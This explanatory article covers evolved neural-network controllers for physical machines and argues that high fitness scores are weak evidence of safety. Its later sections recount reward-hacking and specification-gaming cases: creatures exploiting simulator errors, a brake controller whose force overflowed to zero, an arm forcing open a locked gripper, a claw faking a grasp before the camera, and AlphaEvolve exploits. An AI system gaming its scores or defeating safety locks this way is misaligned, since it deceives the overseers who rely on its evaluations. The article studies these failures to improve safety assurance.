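# Evolved neural-network controllers for physical systems and the evidence for their safety

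## What an evolved neural controller is and how it is made

An evolved neural controller is a neural network that controls a physical machine and whose settings were produced by artificial evolution. A computer generates many candidate networks, tries each one at the task (usually in a simulator), discards the poor performers and makes altered copies of the good ones. After enough rounds, some candidate does the job well, and engineers can connect it to motors, rotors or valves. The engineers write the rule for scoring candidates, but nobody designs the resulting behaviour. The scores cover only the situations in which the computer tried the candidates, so engineers need separate evidence to establish whether the machine will stay within safe limits in other situations.

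Researchers call this way of making networks neuroevolution. Miikkulainen (2025) announced the field's first textbook, *Neuroevolution*, in a November 2025 notice to fellow researchers titled *neuroevolution book*. He wrote the textbook with Sebastian Risi, Yujin Tang and David Ha.

### The control loop

Control engineers call the machine or process being controlled, such as a cart, a quadrotor or a chemical reactor, the plant. Sensors measure the plant's state, the controller turns the measurements into a command, and actuators such as motors and valves carry out the command. The sensors then measure the plant's new state, and the cycle repeats many times a second. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop, or feedback loop, because each command depends on the effects of earlier ones.

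In a neural controller, a network does the middle step:

u = π_θ(x)

Here x is the list of sensor readings, u is the command to the actuators, and θ (theta) is the list of all the network's adjustable numbers. The function π_θ goes by the name of policy. For a small network with one layer of hidden units the calculation is

h = tanh(W₁x + b₁)

u = tanh(W₂h + b₂)

The matrices W hold the connection weights, the vectors b hold constant offsets (biases), and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. Risi and colleagues give the same construction with two hidden layers in *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, a chapter of the textbook. They point out that once all the weights and biases are put in a single list, the network is a deterministic function of its input and that list. Evolution modifies this list. Some controllers are recurrent, meaning that they carry part of their internal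 activity over from one step to the next, so they can use past readings as well as the present one.

The network only partly determines what the machine does. The plant's next state depends on the network's command, the present state and disturbances such as gusts or friction, and that next state becomes the network's next input. A scenario is a starting state and one sequence of disturbances. A network that balances one pole may fail to balance a longer one, so a claim about a controller's safety is meaningful only for a given plant and set of scenarios.

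### One generation on the cart-pole

The cart-pole is the usual first exercise. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a short track, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the common version, which *MorphoNAS* (2025) used to test its evolved networks, the controller can only choose between pushing left and pushing right, and the best possible score is 500. In *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control* (2026), the controller also chooses how hard to push. A trial ends early if the pole leans past a set angle or the cart moves too far from the centre of the track. The distance limit is 2.4 metres in *Bellman Memory Units* (2025).

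A genetic algorithm first needs a way to encode each candidate network. A network with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output has 4 × 8 = 32 weights into the hidden layer, 8 hidden biases, 8 weights into the output and 1 output bias, which makes 49 parameters. Those 49 numbers, listed in a fixed order, are the candidate's genotype. Early genetic algorithms stored each number as a string of binary digits. In *Genetic algorithms in control systems engineering*, Fleming and Purshouse report a shift towards floating-point numbers, which are faster to handle and more precise. The first generation is 100 of these 49-number lists, filled at random.

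To score the candidates, the computer builds a network from each list, has it control a simulated cart, and counts the steps until the pole falls or the trial reaches its limit of 500. The rule that turns a trial into a score is called the fitness function, and here the score is the number of steps. Scoring 100 candidates takes up to 50,000 simulated steps, and fewer while most networks still drop the pole early. Real runs repeat this over many generations. The experiments in *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) used populations of 50 to 300 networks over 500 generations, with one trial per network per generation. A population of 100 would need 50,000 trials and up to 25 million steps. At the simulator's usual fifty steps per second, that many steps would take nearly six days on a real cart, which is the main reason evolution mostly happens in simulation.

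A weak network can score well in a single trial if it happens to get an easy start. To reduce this effect, Risi and colleagues, who evolved a simulated two-legged walker on random terrain, used each candidate's mean score over 16 trials as its fitness. The final controller averaged more than 300 points over 100 new trials, compared with 220 to 230 without averaging, but the search used 16 times as much simulation. Husbands, Harvey and colleagues (1997), in *Artificial Evolution*, used a stricter method, scoring each candidate by the worst of its four trials.

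The next step is selection. In the textbook's *Introduction*, the algorithm keeps the 20 best lists out of 100 and deletes the other 80, a method called truncation selection. It converges quickly but can leave the population with little variety. Risi and colleagues list alternatives in *The Basics*. One is tournament selection, in which the algorithm draws a small group at random and makes the best of that group a parent, so a middling candidate still has some chance.

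Recombination, or crossover, then builds new lists from the survivors. In single-point crossover, the algorithm cuts two parent lists at the same random place, say after the 17th number, and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. In uniform crossover, it picks each of the 49 numbers from one parent or the other at random. Crossover is harder with neural networks because the same hidden units can appear in different orders. Two networks with their hidden units ordered A-B-C and C-B-A can behave identically, yet crossing them may give A-B-A, a child that lacks unit C even though both parents had it.

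Last comes mutation, which adds small random amounts to the child's numbers:

θ′ = θ + σε

where ε is a list of random draws from a standard normal distribution and σ sets their size. When 80 children have filled the gaps, the population is back at 100 and the next round of scoring begins.

Many variations on this cycle work. In *Deep Neuroevolution*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017) left out crossover. Each new candidate was a mutated copy of one of the top scorers, except for one unaltered copy of the best, a precaution known as elitism. Because scores were noisy, they ran each of the top ten candidates through 30 more trials before choosing the best. With this simple method, they evolved networks of more than four million parameters to play Atari video games from the screen image.

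### Evolution strategies, CMA-ES and NEAT

An evolution strategy, in the form that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used at the AI company OpenAI, has no surviving parents. It holds one list θ and in each round makes n noisy copies of it, θ + σεᵢ. Each copy gets one trial and a score Fᵢ. Then the algorithm moves θ by a weighted sum of the noise:

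θ ← θ + α · (1/nσ) · Σᵢ Fᵢεᵢ

where α is a step size. If the copies with a larger 12th weight tended to balance the pole for longer, the 12th weight goes up. Bad copies contribute as well as good ones, since they indicate which way not to go. Salimans and colleagues also tried every noise list together with its mirror image, −ε, and replaced the raw scores by ranks, so that one freak result could not dominate the sum.

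An evolution strategy estimates a gradient, although evolution is commonly said to need none. A gradient is the direction in which a score rises fastest. Most neural network training computes it by backpropagation, working backwards through the network's equations. An evolution strategy instead uses the sum above to estimate it from scores alone, and needs no equations for the plant. For this reason, Such and colleagues class evolution strategies as gradient-based and only their own genetic algorithm as gradient-free. Strictly, the sum estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the score, its average over networks scattered around θ. The blurring is useful on the cart-pole, where a tiny change in a network weight can flip a push from left to right, so the raw score jumps about and has no dependable slope.

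The cloud in that method is round and keeps the same size throughout. CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, also adapts the cloud's shape. In the simplified account in *The Basics*, each round has four steps. The algorithm samples candidates from a normal distribution with mean m, scores them, and takes the best quarter. The average of that quarter becomes the new mean. It then computes the spread of the same quarter around the *old* mean,

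C = (1/N_best) · Σᵢ (θᵢ − m)(θᵢ − m)ᵀ

and samples the next generation with this covariance matrix C. Measuring from the old mean stretches the cloud along the direction in which the good candidates lay, so the search takes longer strides while the best solutions are far off and narrows when they are near. The price is the size of C. For 49 parameters it has 1,225 distinct entries, which is nothing, but for 10,000 it has about 50 million. Risi and colleagues recommend the method below a thousand parameters and find it usable up to around 10,000 with patience. Small controllers fit comfortably within that.

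All these methods keep the network wiring that a person chose. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2002), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Evolving Neural Network Topologies*, used pole balancing to argue for evolving the wiring too. Their method, NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), begins with networks that have no hidden units. On the cart-pole that would mean four inputs and a bias connected directly to the output, with five weights in all. Mutation can change a weight, add a connection, or insert a new unit within an existing connection. Each new connection receives a permanent serial number, and when NEAT crosses two networks, it lines up the connections that share a number, which deals with the A-B-C problem. NEAT also groups similar networks into species, measuring similarity by how many connections two networks do not share and how much the weights differ on those they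 do. Networks compete mainly within their own species, which gives a new structure some generations to tune its weights before it has to match the established ones.

Evolved controllers can be very small. In a harder task with two poles of different lengths on one cart and no velocity readings, NEAT found a controller with a single hidden unit that feeds back into itself. The unit computes how fast the difference between the two pole angles is changing, which is enough to solve the task. An engineer can read a network of that size and follow why it pushes the cart when it does, which is hardly possible with one that has four million parameters.

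Researchers call all of these methods neuroevolution, a term for any use of evolutionary search to set a neural network's weights, its structure or both. Salimans and colleagues classify their own method as neuroevolution, although its arithmetic resembles ordinary network training more than breeding.

### Reinforcement learning and the basic contrast

The main alternative is reinforcement learning, which trains a controller from rewards that arrive step by step. On the cart-pole, the basic reward is +1 for every step with the pole still up. Designers often refine this reward. In *Low-power analogue neural networks with trainable nonlinear connections for continuous control*, the learner loses part of that point for distance from the centre, speed, lean and rotation. The central difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions led to a later result. A pole may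 fall at step 90 because of a push at step 60. Most methods handle this by learning a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given state.

In Q-learning, a classic method, the estimate Q(s, a) covers a state s and an action a. After each step, with reward r and new state s′, the algorithm corrects it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The better-informed estimate is the reward just received plus the best value available from the new state, discounted by the factor γ. The controller then picks the action with the highest Q. *Bellman Memory Units* applies this method to the cart-pole, with a penalty of 10 when the pole falls. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the policy network directly. They vary its actions at random and use gradients to make the actions that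 preceded high reward more likely. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches, using one network to choose actions and another to estimate value.

An evolutionary algorithm usually uses only the total reward from each trial, while reinforcement learning uses the reward at every step. Evolution also varies the network's weights and keeps them fixed throughout a trial, whereas reinforcement learning typically varies the individual actions. Salimans and colleagues show that the noise in a basic policy gradient estimate grows almost in proportion to the length of the trial, while the noise in their evolutionary estimate does not. This favours evolution when trials are long and actions have late effects. When every step carries useful reward, using only the total discards information, and Risi and colleagues acknowledge in *Synergies with Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning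 then often needs less data. Which approach gives the better or safer controller for a particular plant is an empirical question.

The term "reinforcement learning problem" can mislead because many papers use it for any task of this kind, whatever method solves it. This is why the phrase appears in the title of a paper on NEAT.

### Why engineers evolve controllers

In the 1990s, Husbands and colleagues argued that a robot moving about in an untidy world needs a controller whose parts interact heavily. People design complicated systems by dividing them into nearly independent parts with clean interfaces, and Husbands and colleagues saw no evidence that people could design such a controller by traditional analysis. They proposed evolving it instead, which requires only a measure of how well the robot did.

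They tried this on a physical robot, a cylinder 15 centimetres across that hung from a motorised frame and saw through a camera. Each generation of 30 controllers took about an hour and a half. Evolution set both the network and the patches of the camera image that fed it. The first task was to find a wall covered in white paper, and in two runs good controllers appeared in fewer than ten generations. Later the robot had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle. The successful network used a method that no one had suggested. It turned the robot until two image patches differed, which kept it pointed at the triangle's sloping edge.

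A second example is a finless rocket. Small rockets carry large fins for stability, but drag from the fins reduces the altitude they reach. In 2003, Gomez and Miikkulainen evolved a network that kept a simulated rocket straight without fins by adjusting the thrust of its four engines, as Risi and colleagues recount in *Neuroevolution of Behavior*. The simulation modeled the RSX-2, a sounding rocket from Interorbital Systems, according to the lecture slides *Neuroevolution for Control*.

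Fleming and Purshouse make a more modest and probably sounder case. They recommend genetic algorithms for plants that are strongly nonlinear, noisy or poorly understood. Where a plant is well understood and roughly linear and trusted solutions exist, they expect conventional design to work better than evolution. The cart-pole, whose value is as a test bed, belongs to the second group because a simple linear controller balances it well near the upright position.

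### Safety assurance and what can go wrong

Fleming and Purshouse also doubted that genetic algorithms suited safety-critical work. The search involves chance and does not guarantee a good result, and they thought the supporting theory was unlikely to satisfy standards agencies. Chance matters most when the algorithm runs while the machine is operating. If the search finishes beforehand, the weights stop changing and engineers can examine the network like any other component.

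The limited range of conditions these controllers can handle is harder to overcome. Risi and colleagues write that evolved controllers like the rocket's work well in the conditions they were trained in but extend poorly to new ones. Neural networks interpolate well between familiar cases but extrapolate badly beyond them. Physical systems meet new conditions as sensors drift, actuators wear, the weather changes and floors get wet.

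Safety assurance is the evidence and argument that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated use. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The claim applies only to the plant and range of conditions in the stated use. For example, a thousand simulated trials in which a cart-pole controller scores 500 support claims only about that simulated cart, started from similar states. To make such claims checkable, engineers write safety constraints, which are limits on state or action that the machine must never cross, such as a maximum tilt or speed.

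When a laboratory cart-pole violates a constraint, the cart slams into the end of its track, but failures in larger systems can hurt people. A quadrotor that loses its balance can fall or hit a bystander with its rotors. A robot arm can crush a hand, and a walking robot can topple onto someone nearby. A wrong command to a valve can overpressure a vessel and release hot or toxic material, and a rocket that veers off course is still carrying its remaining fuel.

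## Why a high fitness score does not show that a controller is safe

Inferring that a controller is safe from its high fitness score requires several assumptions: the trials covered the conditions the machine will meet, the score falls whenever the machine does harm, the finished product uses the same network that was scored, and the score reflects the controller's ability rather than luck. Any of these assumptions can be false even when the score is high.

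### From score to safety

Controllers that score equally well in trials can perform differently in other conditions. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved networks for pairs of simulated e-pucks, wheeled robots about seven centimetres across, which had to find a patch of food in a one-metre arena. Fitness was the share of time the robots spent on the patch. Three separate runs produced controllers that scored 0.57, 0.59 and 0.60 in fresh trials, with no statistically significant difference between them. Montes-Gonzalez then tested them in a 1.5-metre arena, a size not used during evolution. The score fell by 5% for the controller whose robots signalled to each other on reaching the food, by 23% for the one whose robots signalled nearly all the time, and by 36% for the one whose robots searched alone.

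Controllers with nearly equal scores can also differ in how much they depend on sensors. Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Reward*, evolved the bodies of simulated soft robots and trained a neural controller for each by reinforcement learning. Two of the walkers scored within 0.2% of each other. When Zhang replaced their networks with a simple rhythmic drive that used no sensors, one robot kept walking while the other barely moved (5.93 points against 2.12). A different rhythmic drive reversed the order, so the test does not show that either robot is sturdier in general. But it suggests that the original score is a poor guide to what happens when feedback is lost.

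Rare failures are especially easy to miss. A controller that fails in one scenario out of a hundred has an 85% chance of completing 16 random trials without a failure (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). Even if it fails once, averaging reduces the effect on its score. A cart-pole controller that scores 500 in fifteen trials and drops the pole at step 250 in the sixteenth still averages 484.

The score may also omit some harms or penalise them too lightly. *Near-Driven Autonomous Rover Navigation in Complex Environments* (2025), which describes a rover controller evolved with NEAT, equates maximising fitness with completing the mission "quickly and safely". That holds only if the score penalises every harm heavily enough. Suppose a rover gains 100 points for each goal it reaches and loses 20 for each collision. A rover that reaches five goals with two collisions scores 460, while one that reaches four goals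 without a collision scores 400, so selection favours the rover that collides. A harm that the formula omits, such as an overheating motor, does not lower the score at all.

Evidence that one network is safe does not show that its descendants are. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, points out that a random mutation of a safe controller need not be safe, and that in some robotics tasks most mutations ruin the behaviour. Suppose a cart-pole controller's response to lean depends on a single connection with a weight of 0.05. A mutation with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes that weight negative about 31% of the time, and the cart then moves away from the falling pole instead of under it. Engineers who evolve a controller further after testing it therefore have to test it again. This problem is less obvious with an evolution strategy, which scores noisy copies of θ and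 then moves θ itself to a new point. Unless somebody tests the final θ separately, the network installed in the machine is one that no trial has covered.

### The luck of the winner

Scores contain luck as well as merit, so an algorithm that takes the highest score tends to take a lucky candidate. Suppose that 200 controllers are all equally good, with a true average score of μ, and that chance adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ = 10 to each score:

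Sᵢ = μ + σzᵢ

Here each zᵢ is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score is then

max Sᵢ = μ + σ · max zᵢ

and what remains is to find how large the largest of 200 draws usually is. One draw falls below a value m with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All 200 fall below m with probability Φ(m)²⁰⁰, which equals one half when

Φ(m) = 0.5^(1/200) ≈ 0.9965

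This gives m ≈ 2.70, so in a typical run the winner looks 27 points better than it is. (The mean is slightly higher, about 27.5, because the largest draw is occasionally very large.) The difference is entirely luck, since the 200 controllers are equally good.

*Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a general formula for this result, in which the average overstatement equals the standard deviation of the noise times a factor that grows slowly with the number of candidates. With σ = 10, the average overstatement is about 15 points for 10 candidates and 32 for 1,000. Repeating trials helps more, because averaging each score over 16 trials divides the noise by four and reduces the 27-point overstatement to about 7.

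Real candidates differ in merit, so only part of the winner's lead is luck. If true merit varies across the population with standard deviation τ, a candidate with score y has an expected true merit of

μ + λ(y − μ), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When merit and noise vary equally, λ is one half, and on average half of any lead comes from noise. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated the value of the prize. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million.

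Fresh trials remove this bias because a network's luck in them is independent of its luck in the trials used to select it. Montes-Gonzalez's algorithm picked the best of 48 networks in each generation on only six trials. He therefore ran the winners of the last ten generations through 12 new trials to choose a champion, then tested the champion in another 100. Those 100 trials matter because choosing among ten networks on 12 trials again favours lucky ones.

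A simulator is a model, and its errors recur in every trial, so fresh trials in the same simulator do not correct them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) contains a constructed example in which a predictive model is accurate on ordinary data and the analyst evaluates the chosen option on separate data, yet the promised gain does not exist. The optimiser has picked an option in a region with little data, where the model is wrong.

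Elitism can preserve a lucky score indefinitely. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) describes this problem in quality-diversity algorithms, which evolve a large archive of different good solutions rather than a single best one. *Exploring the Performance-Reproducibility Trade-off in Quality-Diversity* (2024) gives the extreme example of a robot controller that walks only 1% of the time. If its one trial succeeds, the archive stores it as a controller that can walk.

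*Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) proves that some simple algorithms make good progress even when noise makes a constant fraction of their scores wrong, and that they do better without re-testing the parents. An engineer may therefore have good reason to evolve a controller on noisy scores, but it is a mistake to report the winning score as a measurement of that controller.

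### Lehman's five problems

In a 2019 analysis, Lehman borrows the five safety problems that Amodei and colleagues listed for machine learning in general, along with their running example of a robot that cleans an office. He supposes that evolution produced the robot's controller and asks how each problem would arise.

A negative side effect is damage that a machine does while reaching its goal. For example, a robot might knock over a vase as it crosses a room, and its score would not drop because the fitness function measures only whether it arrives. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the room that might break.

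Reward hacking means scoring well without achieving the goal. For example, a robot that earns points for every mess it cleans up can earn more by making new messes.

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging a system's behavior when accurate evaluation takes too long to repeat often. Measuring how dirty a carpet is before and after cleaning gives an accurate score, but it takes time, and evolution needs thousands of scores. Counting the dirt that the robot picks up is quicker, but a robot can raise its score by knocking over a plant and picking up the soil. If a person only glances at the room, a robot that sweeps dirt under the rug will pass.

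Safe exploration is the problem of avoiding harm during the search. A penalty for broken vases affects the search only after some candidate breaks one. In a simulator, this does no real damage. But if engineers continue evolving a walking robot's controller on the real robot, a bad mutation can make the robot fall and damage itself.

Lehman uses the term "distributional shift" for conditions that differ from those in training. For example, a quadrotor controller evolved in still air may respond to a gust with the wrong rotor. Lehman observes that researchers in evolutionary robotics often test a controller in the same situations it evolved in, so they learn little about how badly it might behave in others.

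He also explains that the field had paid these problems little attention because its usual experiment puts a simulated wheeled robot in an enclosure with some walls and perhaps a light switch, where it can't break anything or hurt anyone. The absence of accidents in such experiments is therefore weak evidence that a machine would be safe in an office.

### Evolved controllers that scored well for the wrong reasons

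*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprising results, mostly from the researchers who obtained them. Several involve physical control. Not all of the controllers are neural networks, but this matters little because the problem is what the algorithm selected for.

The best-known example comes from Karl Sims, who in 1994 evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. The creatures had to move over land, and their fitness was their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like motion. Instead, tall, rigid creatures evolved that fell over, turning height into speed. Some added a somersault to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

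Fixing one loophole in a fitness measure can open another. Peter Krcah evolved similar creatures to jump, and measured fitness as the greatest height reached by the centre of gravity. Some runs produced a tall tower that stood still. Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by the block that started lowest. Scores on some runs rose almost tenfold. When he watched the creatures, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump.

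In other cases the fitness function was reasonable but the simulator was wrong. When Sims evolved creatures to swim, some moved quickly through the water by twitching small body parts very fast. His simulator used the Euler method, which treats forces and velocities as constant during each small time step. With fast movements, the resulting errors accumulated and gave the creatures energy they should not have had. After Sims fixed the physics, the creatures evolved realistic ways to move.

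Nick Cheney and colleagues found a related fault when they evolved soft robots to travel across the ground. To save computation, their simulator took longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. Robots evolved to have only a few cells, and during the long steps their lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected contact. The force that corrected the overlap pushed the cells back up, so the robots moved by vibrating, using energy that the simulation error had added. Cheney's team raised the minimum body size, increased the damping at the ground and changed how the simulator set its time steps.

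In the case closest to real safety engineering, from 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to stop an aircraft landing on a carrier by varying the pressure on two drums attached to the braking cable. The score rewarded low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot, so it included the relevant harm. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the computed force exceeded the largest number the program could store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing when a real pilot would have suffered enormous deceleration. Correcting the force calculation would close this loophole, and Feldt went on to propose using evolution to find software bugs.

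Disabling an actuator may not remove the ability it provided. Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm, to evolve ways for a robot arm to move a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment they locked the gripper shut, expecting that the arm would only be able to push the box. The search produced movements that struck the box at an angle that forced the fingers open, after which the gripper held the box firmly. The team treated this as a discovery, but if the gripper had been locked as a safety measure, the same behavior would have defeated it.

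*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel with 26 more accounts, includes two from evolutionary search. In one, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used CMA-ES to evolve a small controller for the video game Doom inside a neural network trained to imitate the game. The controller moved in ways that stopped the monsters in the imitation from ever firing, but the same movements do not stop them in the actual game. The same thing could happen to a robot controller evolved in a learned simulator.

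Evolving a system on real hardware does not rule out exploits. Bird and Layzell evolved a physical circuit to oscillate at 25 kHz, with a score that rewarded a strong signal, the right frequency and a steady rhythm over two milliseconds. The winning circuit was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial, instead of producing its own oscillation. Because it relied on those signals, such a circuit might do nothing in another room.

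New exploits reported in 2026 come mostly from the evolution of computer programs. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to mutate programs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, reports that reward hacking was a frequent failure. One user found that the system had defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. Although a reviewing program checked the scoring rules for known loopholes before the runs, new exploits still commonly appeared.

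### The limits of case reports

Each of these cases shows that a particular kind of failure can happen, but none gives a failure rate, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing odd occurred. Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 accounts from 90 submissions and described the result as a "greatest hits" collection, so they were selecting for surprise. But many failures are never published. Lehman explains that experimenters usually notice an exploit while still setting up, patch the fitness function and publish only the polished version. These two biases work in opposite directions, and we can't tell from the collection which is larger.

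Lehman and colleagues think that evolution probably surprises researchers most often when they select a different behaviour from the one they meant to select. Their judgement deserves some weight because they know the field well, but it is an impression.

These cases are also biased toward exploits that are easy to notice, and this may be the most important bias for safety. Researchers caught most of the exploits because something looked odd, such as a tenfold jump in score, a perfect landing on the first attempt or a ridiculous video. They would have had no reason to investigate a controller that scored plausibly and misbehaved only in rare conditions. The cases provide little evidence about severity either, since most of them happened in simulators, where a fall does no damage.

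### Does reinforcement learning have the same faults?

Little of this is specific to evolution. Dharna and colleagues recount how researchers used reinforcement learning to train a robot claw to grasp objects, with rewards based on people's judgements of video clips. The claw learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to push ramps through the walls of the arena, out of the seekers' reach.

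Cully and colleagues evolved gaits for a six-legged robot and searched for the fastest one at every level of foot contact, including zero, which they thought impossible. For zero contact, the search found a gait in which the robot walked upside down on its elbows. Years later, Batra and colleagues got a similar result using a method that combines reinforcement learning with a search for diverse behaviour. Their simulated humanoid slid along on its hips with its feet hardly touching the floor.

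In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) tested 25 controllers for simulated walking robots from a public library in random scenarios, looking for falls and other unsafe states. Of the 22 that reinforcement learning had produced, 18 failed, although their rewards had included a bonus for staying in a safe state. The other three came from a random-search method closely related to evolution strategies, and one failed. Three controllers are too few for a comparison, but the 18 failures show that high reward is also poor evidence of safety. Curcio and colleagues add that reinforcement learning papers usually report peak performance from the last tenth of training, which risks the same bias as picking the best of 200 noisy scores.

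An engineer choosing between the two methods should therefore count reward hacking against both. A high score still does not show that a controller is safe, whichever method produced it.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how a program that gets an inflated score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring can take over an evolving population. It can dominate the choice of parents until its descendants fill the population, after which further search is nearly useless. The paper's system has a separate AI agent read every high-scoring program and bars suspected cheats from becoming parents. The same takeover can occur among robot controllers, where a cheat may be harder to recognise from a list of weights.

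Lehman left open whether evolution raises different kinds of safety problems from other machine learning. He suggested that it might, because evolutionary algorithms do not formally follow a gradient and some of them pursue variety instead of a fixed objective. Feldt's aircraft brake may be an example of how the lack of a gradient could matter. The score improves suddenly where the force rolls over to zero, and no slope leads to that point, but a random mutation can land on it. However, reinforcement learning also tries random actions and can find similar flaws by chance. To answer Lehman's question, researchers would have to run both methods on the same plant with the same reward and count the safety violations.

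## Writing safety into the fitness function

If evolution is to favour safe controllers, safety has to affect the score. Most methods start from two numbers for each trial. One is the performance J, such as the number of steps for which the pole stays up. The other is the violation C, which is zero if the machine stayed within its safety constraints. C can be a simple count of violations. In their work on SMC-ES, Curcio and colleagues instead add up how far the machine exceeds the limit at each step:

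C = Σₜ max(0, cₜ)

where cₜ is positive outside the limit and zero or negative inside it. If a cart may move 0.35 metres from the centre of its track and spends two steps at 0.37 metres, C is 0.04.

Some constraints don't need to be in the fitness function. Fleming and Purshouse consider it most efficient to encode candidates so that none of them can break the constraint. For example, a tanh at the network's output keeps every motor command between −1 and 1 whatever the weights are. A limit on a quadrotor's tilt usually has to go in the fitness function, because tilt depends on the quadrotor's body and the wind as well as the motor commands.

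### Ending the trial at a violation

The simplest method is to stop the trial when the machine crosses a limit and let the controller keep the points it has earned so far. This needs no extra settings and saves simulation time. The controller loses only the points it would have earned in the rest of the trial, which is a lot at the start and almost nothing at the end. Suppose a careful cart-pole controller earns 0.9 points a step for all 500 steps, for a total of 450. An aggressive one that earns a full point a step and hits the end of the track at step 480 still scores 30 points more.

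When most steps lose points, a controller can score higher by ending the trial early. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars. In preliminary runs that ended at the first collision, an arm whose only safety term was a collision penalty came to collide in every trial. Hao treats this as a failure to learn, but a quick collision may simply have lost the fewest points, because the reward subtracted the distance to the goal and a fixed penalty at every step.

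The opposite failure is a machine that hardly moves. In *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design*, Díez and Aznar (2026) evolved a controller for four simulated wheeled robots exploring a corridor by camera, and ended the trial as soon as any robot touched anything. An unrefined controller will almost certainly hit something in a long trial, and they expected that starting with long trials would favour robots that stop and wait. They therefore began with trials of 500 steps and gradually lengthened them to 4,500.

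### Subtracting a weighted penalty

A weighted penalty lets the trial continue and charges for each violation:

F = J − wC

Suppose controller A scores 480 with three violations and controller B scores 450 with none. If each violation subtracts a penalty w, A's fitness is 480 − 3w, so A wins whenever w is below 10. That threshold is A's 30-point lead divided by its three violations, so it depends on which controllers are being compared, not on how harmful a violation is. If A had only one violation, w would have to exceed 30 for B to win.

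A very large w can make the search favor idle controllers. With w = 1,000, a controller that scores 490 with one slight violation ends up at −510 and loses to one that scores 20 by doing almost nothing. Early in the search, nearly every capable candidate violates something, so the algorithm breeds from the idle ones. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (2021) describes the same dilemma for reinforcement learning, where too low a weight gives no incentive to respect the constraint and too high a weight can stop training from converging. Even a heavy penalty does not guarantee compliance. In *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers* (2026), networks trained by gradients with a penalty of 100 times the size of the violation still broke some constraints.

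When Díez and Aznar tuned their robots' reward, a weaker collision penalty produced reckless robots, and too small a penalty for stopping produced stationary ones. Too large a reward for turning made the robots spin on the spot. They settled on 5 points for moving forward, 0.5 for turning, −1 for stopping and −10 for a collision. Two steps forward offset the penalty for a collision, so most of the deterrent must have come from ending the trial when a robot collided.

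Systems that combine evolution with reinforcement learning need to penalize constraint violations in both parts. Hu, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Constrained Reinforcement Learning Policy*, studied a system in which an evolving population generates experience for a reinforcement learner. When the penalty applied only to the learner, evolution kept selecting for reward alone, and the learner trained largely on experience from controllers that ignored the constraint.

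### Ranking safe candidates first

Ranking the candidates removes the need for the weight. The algorithm places every safe candidate above every unsafe one, so B now beats A however many points A scores. It orders the safe candidates by J and the unsafe ones by C.

A single formula can apply nearly the same rule. Suppose an engineer is evolving a height controller for a drone. A controller that stays within bounds scores 1 − |e|, where e is its height error. Any other controller scores 0.2 times the share of the trial it spends within bounds. Unsafe controllers therefore never score above 0.2, and any safe controller with an error below 0.8 beats them. The partial credit matters most in the first generations, when no candidate is safe, because it ranks candidates by how close they come.

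A strict ranking can discard useful material. A controller that scores 490 with one slight violation may be a single mutation away from an excellent safe controller, yet it ranks below a safe one that barely works. Stochastic ranking, which Hu and colleagues adopted, gives such candidates a chance. The algorithm sorts the population by repeatedly comparing neighbours. If both are safe, the one with the higher reward goes first. If either is unsafe, the algorithm still compares rewards with probability P_f, and otherwise puts the one with the smaller penalty first:

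φ = max(0, C − ε)²

Here ε is the amount of violation the designer tolerates. With P_f = 0.4 and ε = 0, A would rank ahead of B in 40% of their comparisons. An unsafe candidate can finish at the top, so the engineer has to check the winner's violations separately.

*Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses stochastic ranking, because penalty weights are hard to set. Its algorithm ranks each candidate only against others tested on the same training case, so being tested on an easy case doesn't improve its rank.

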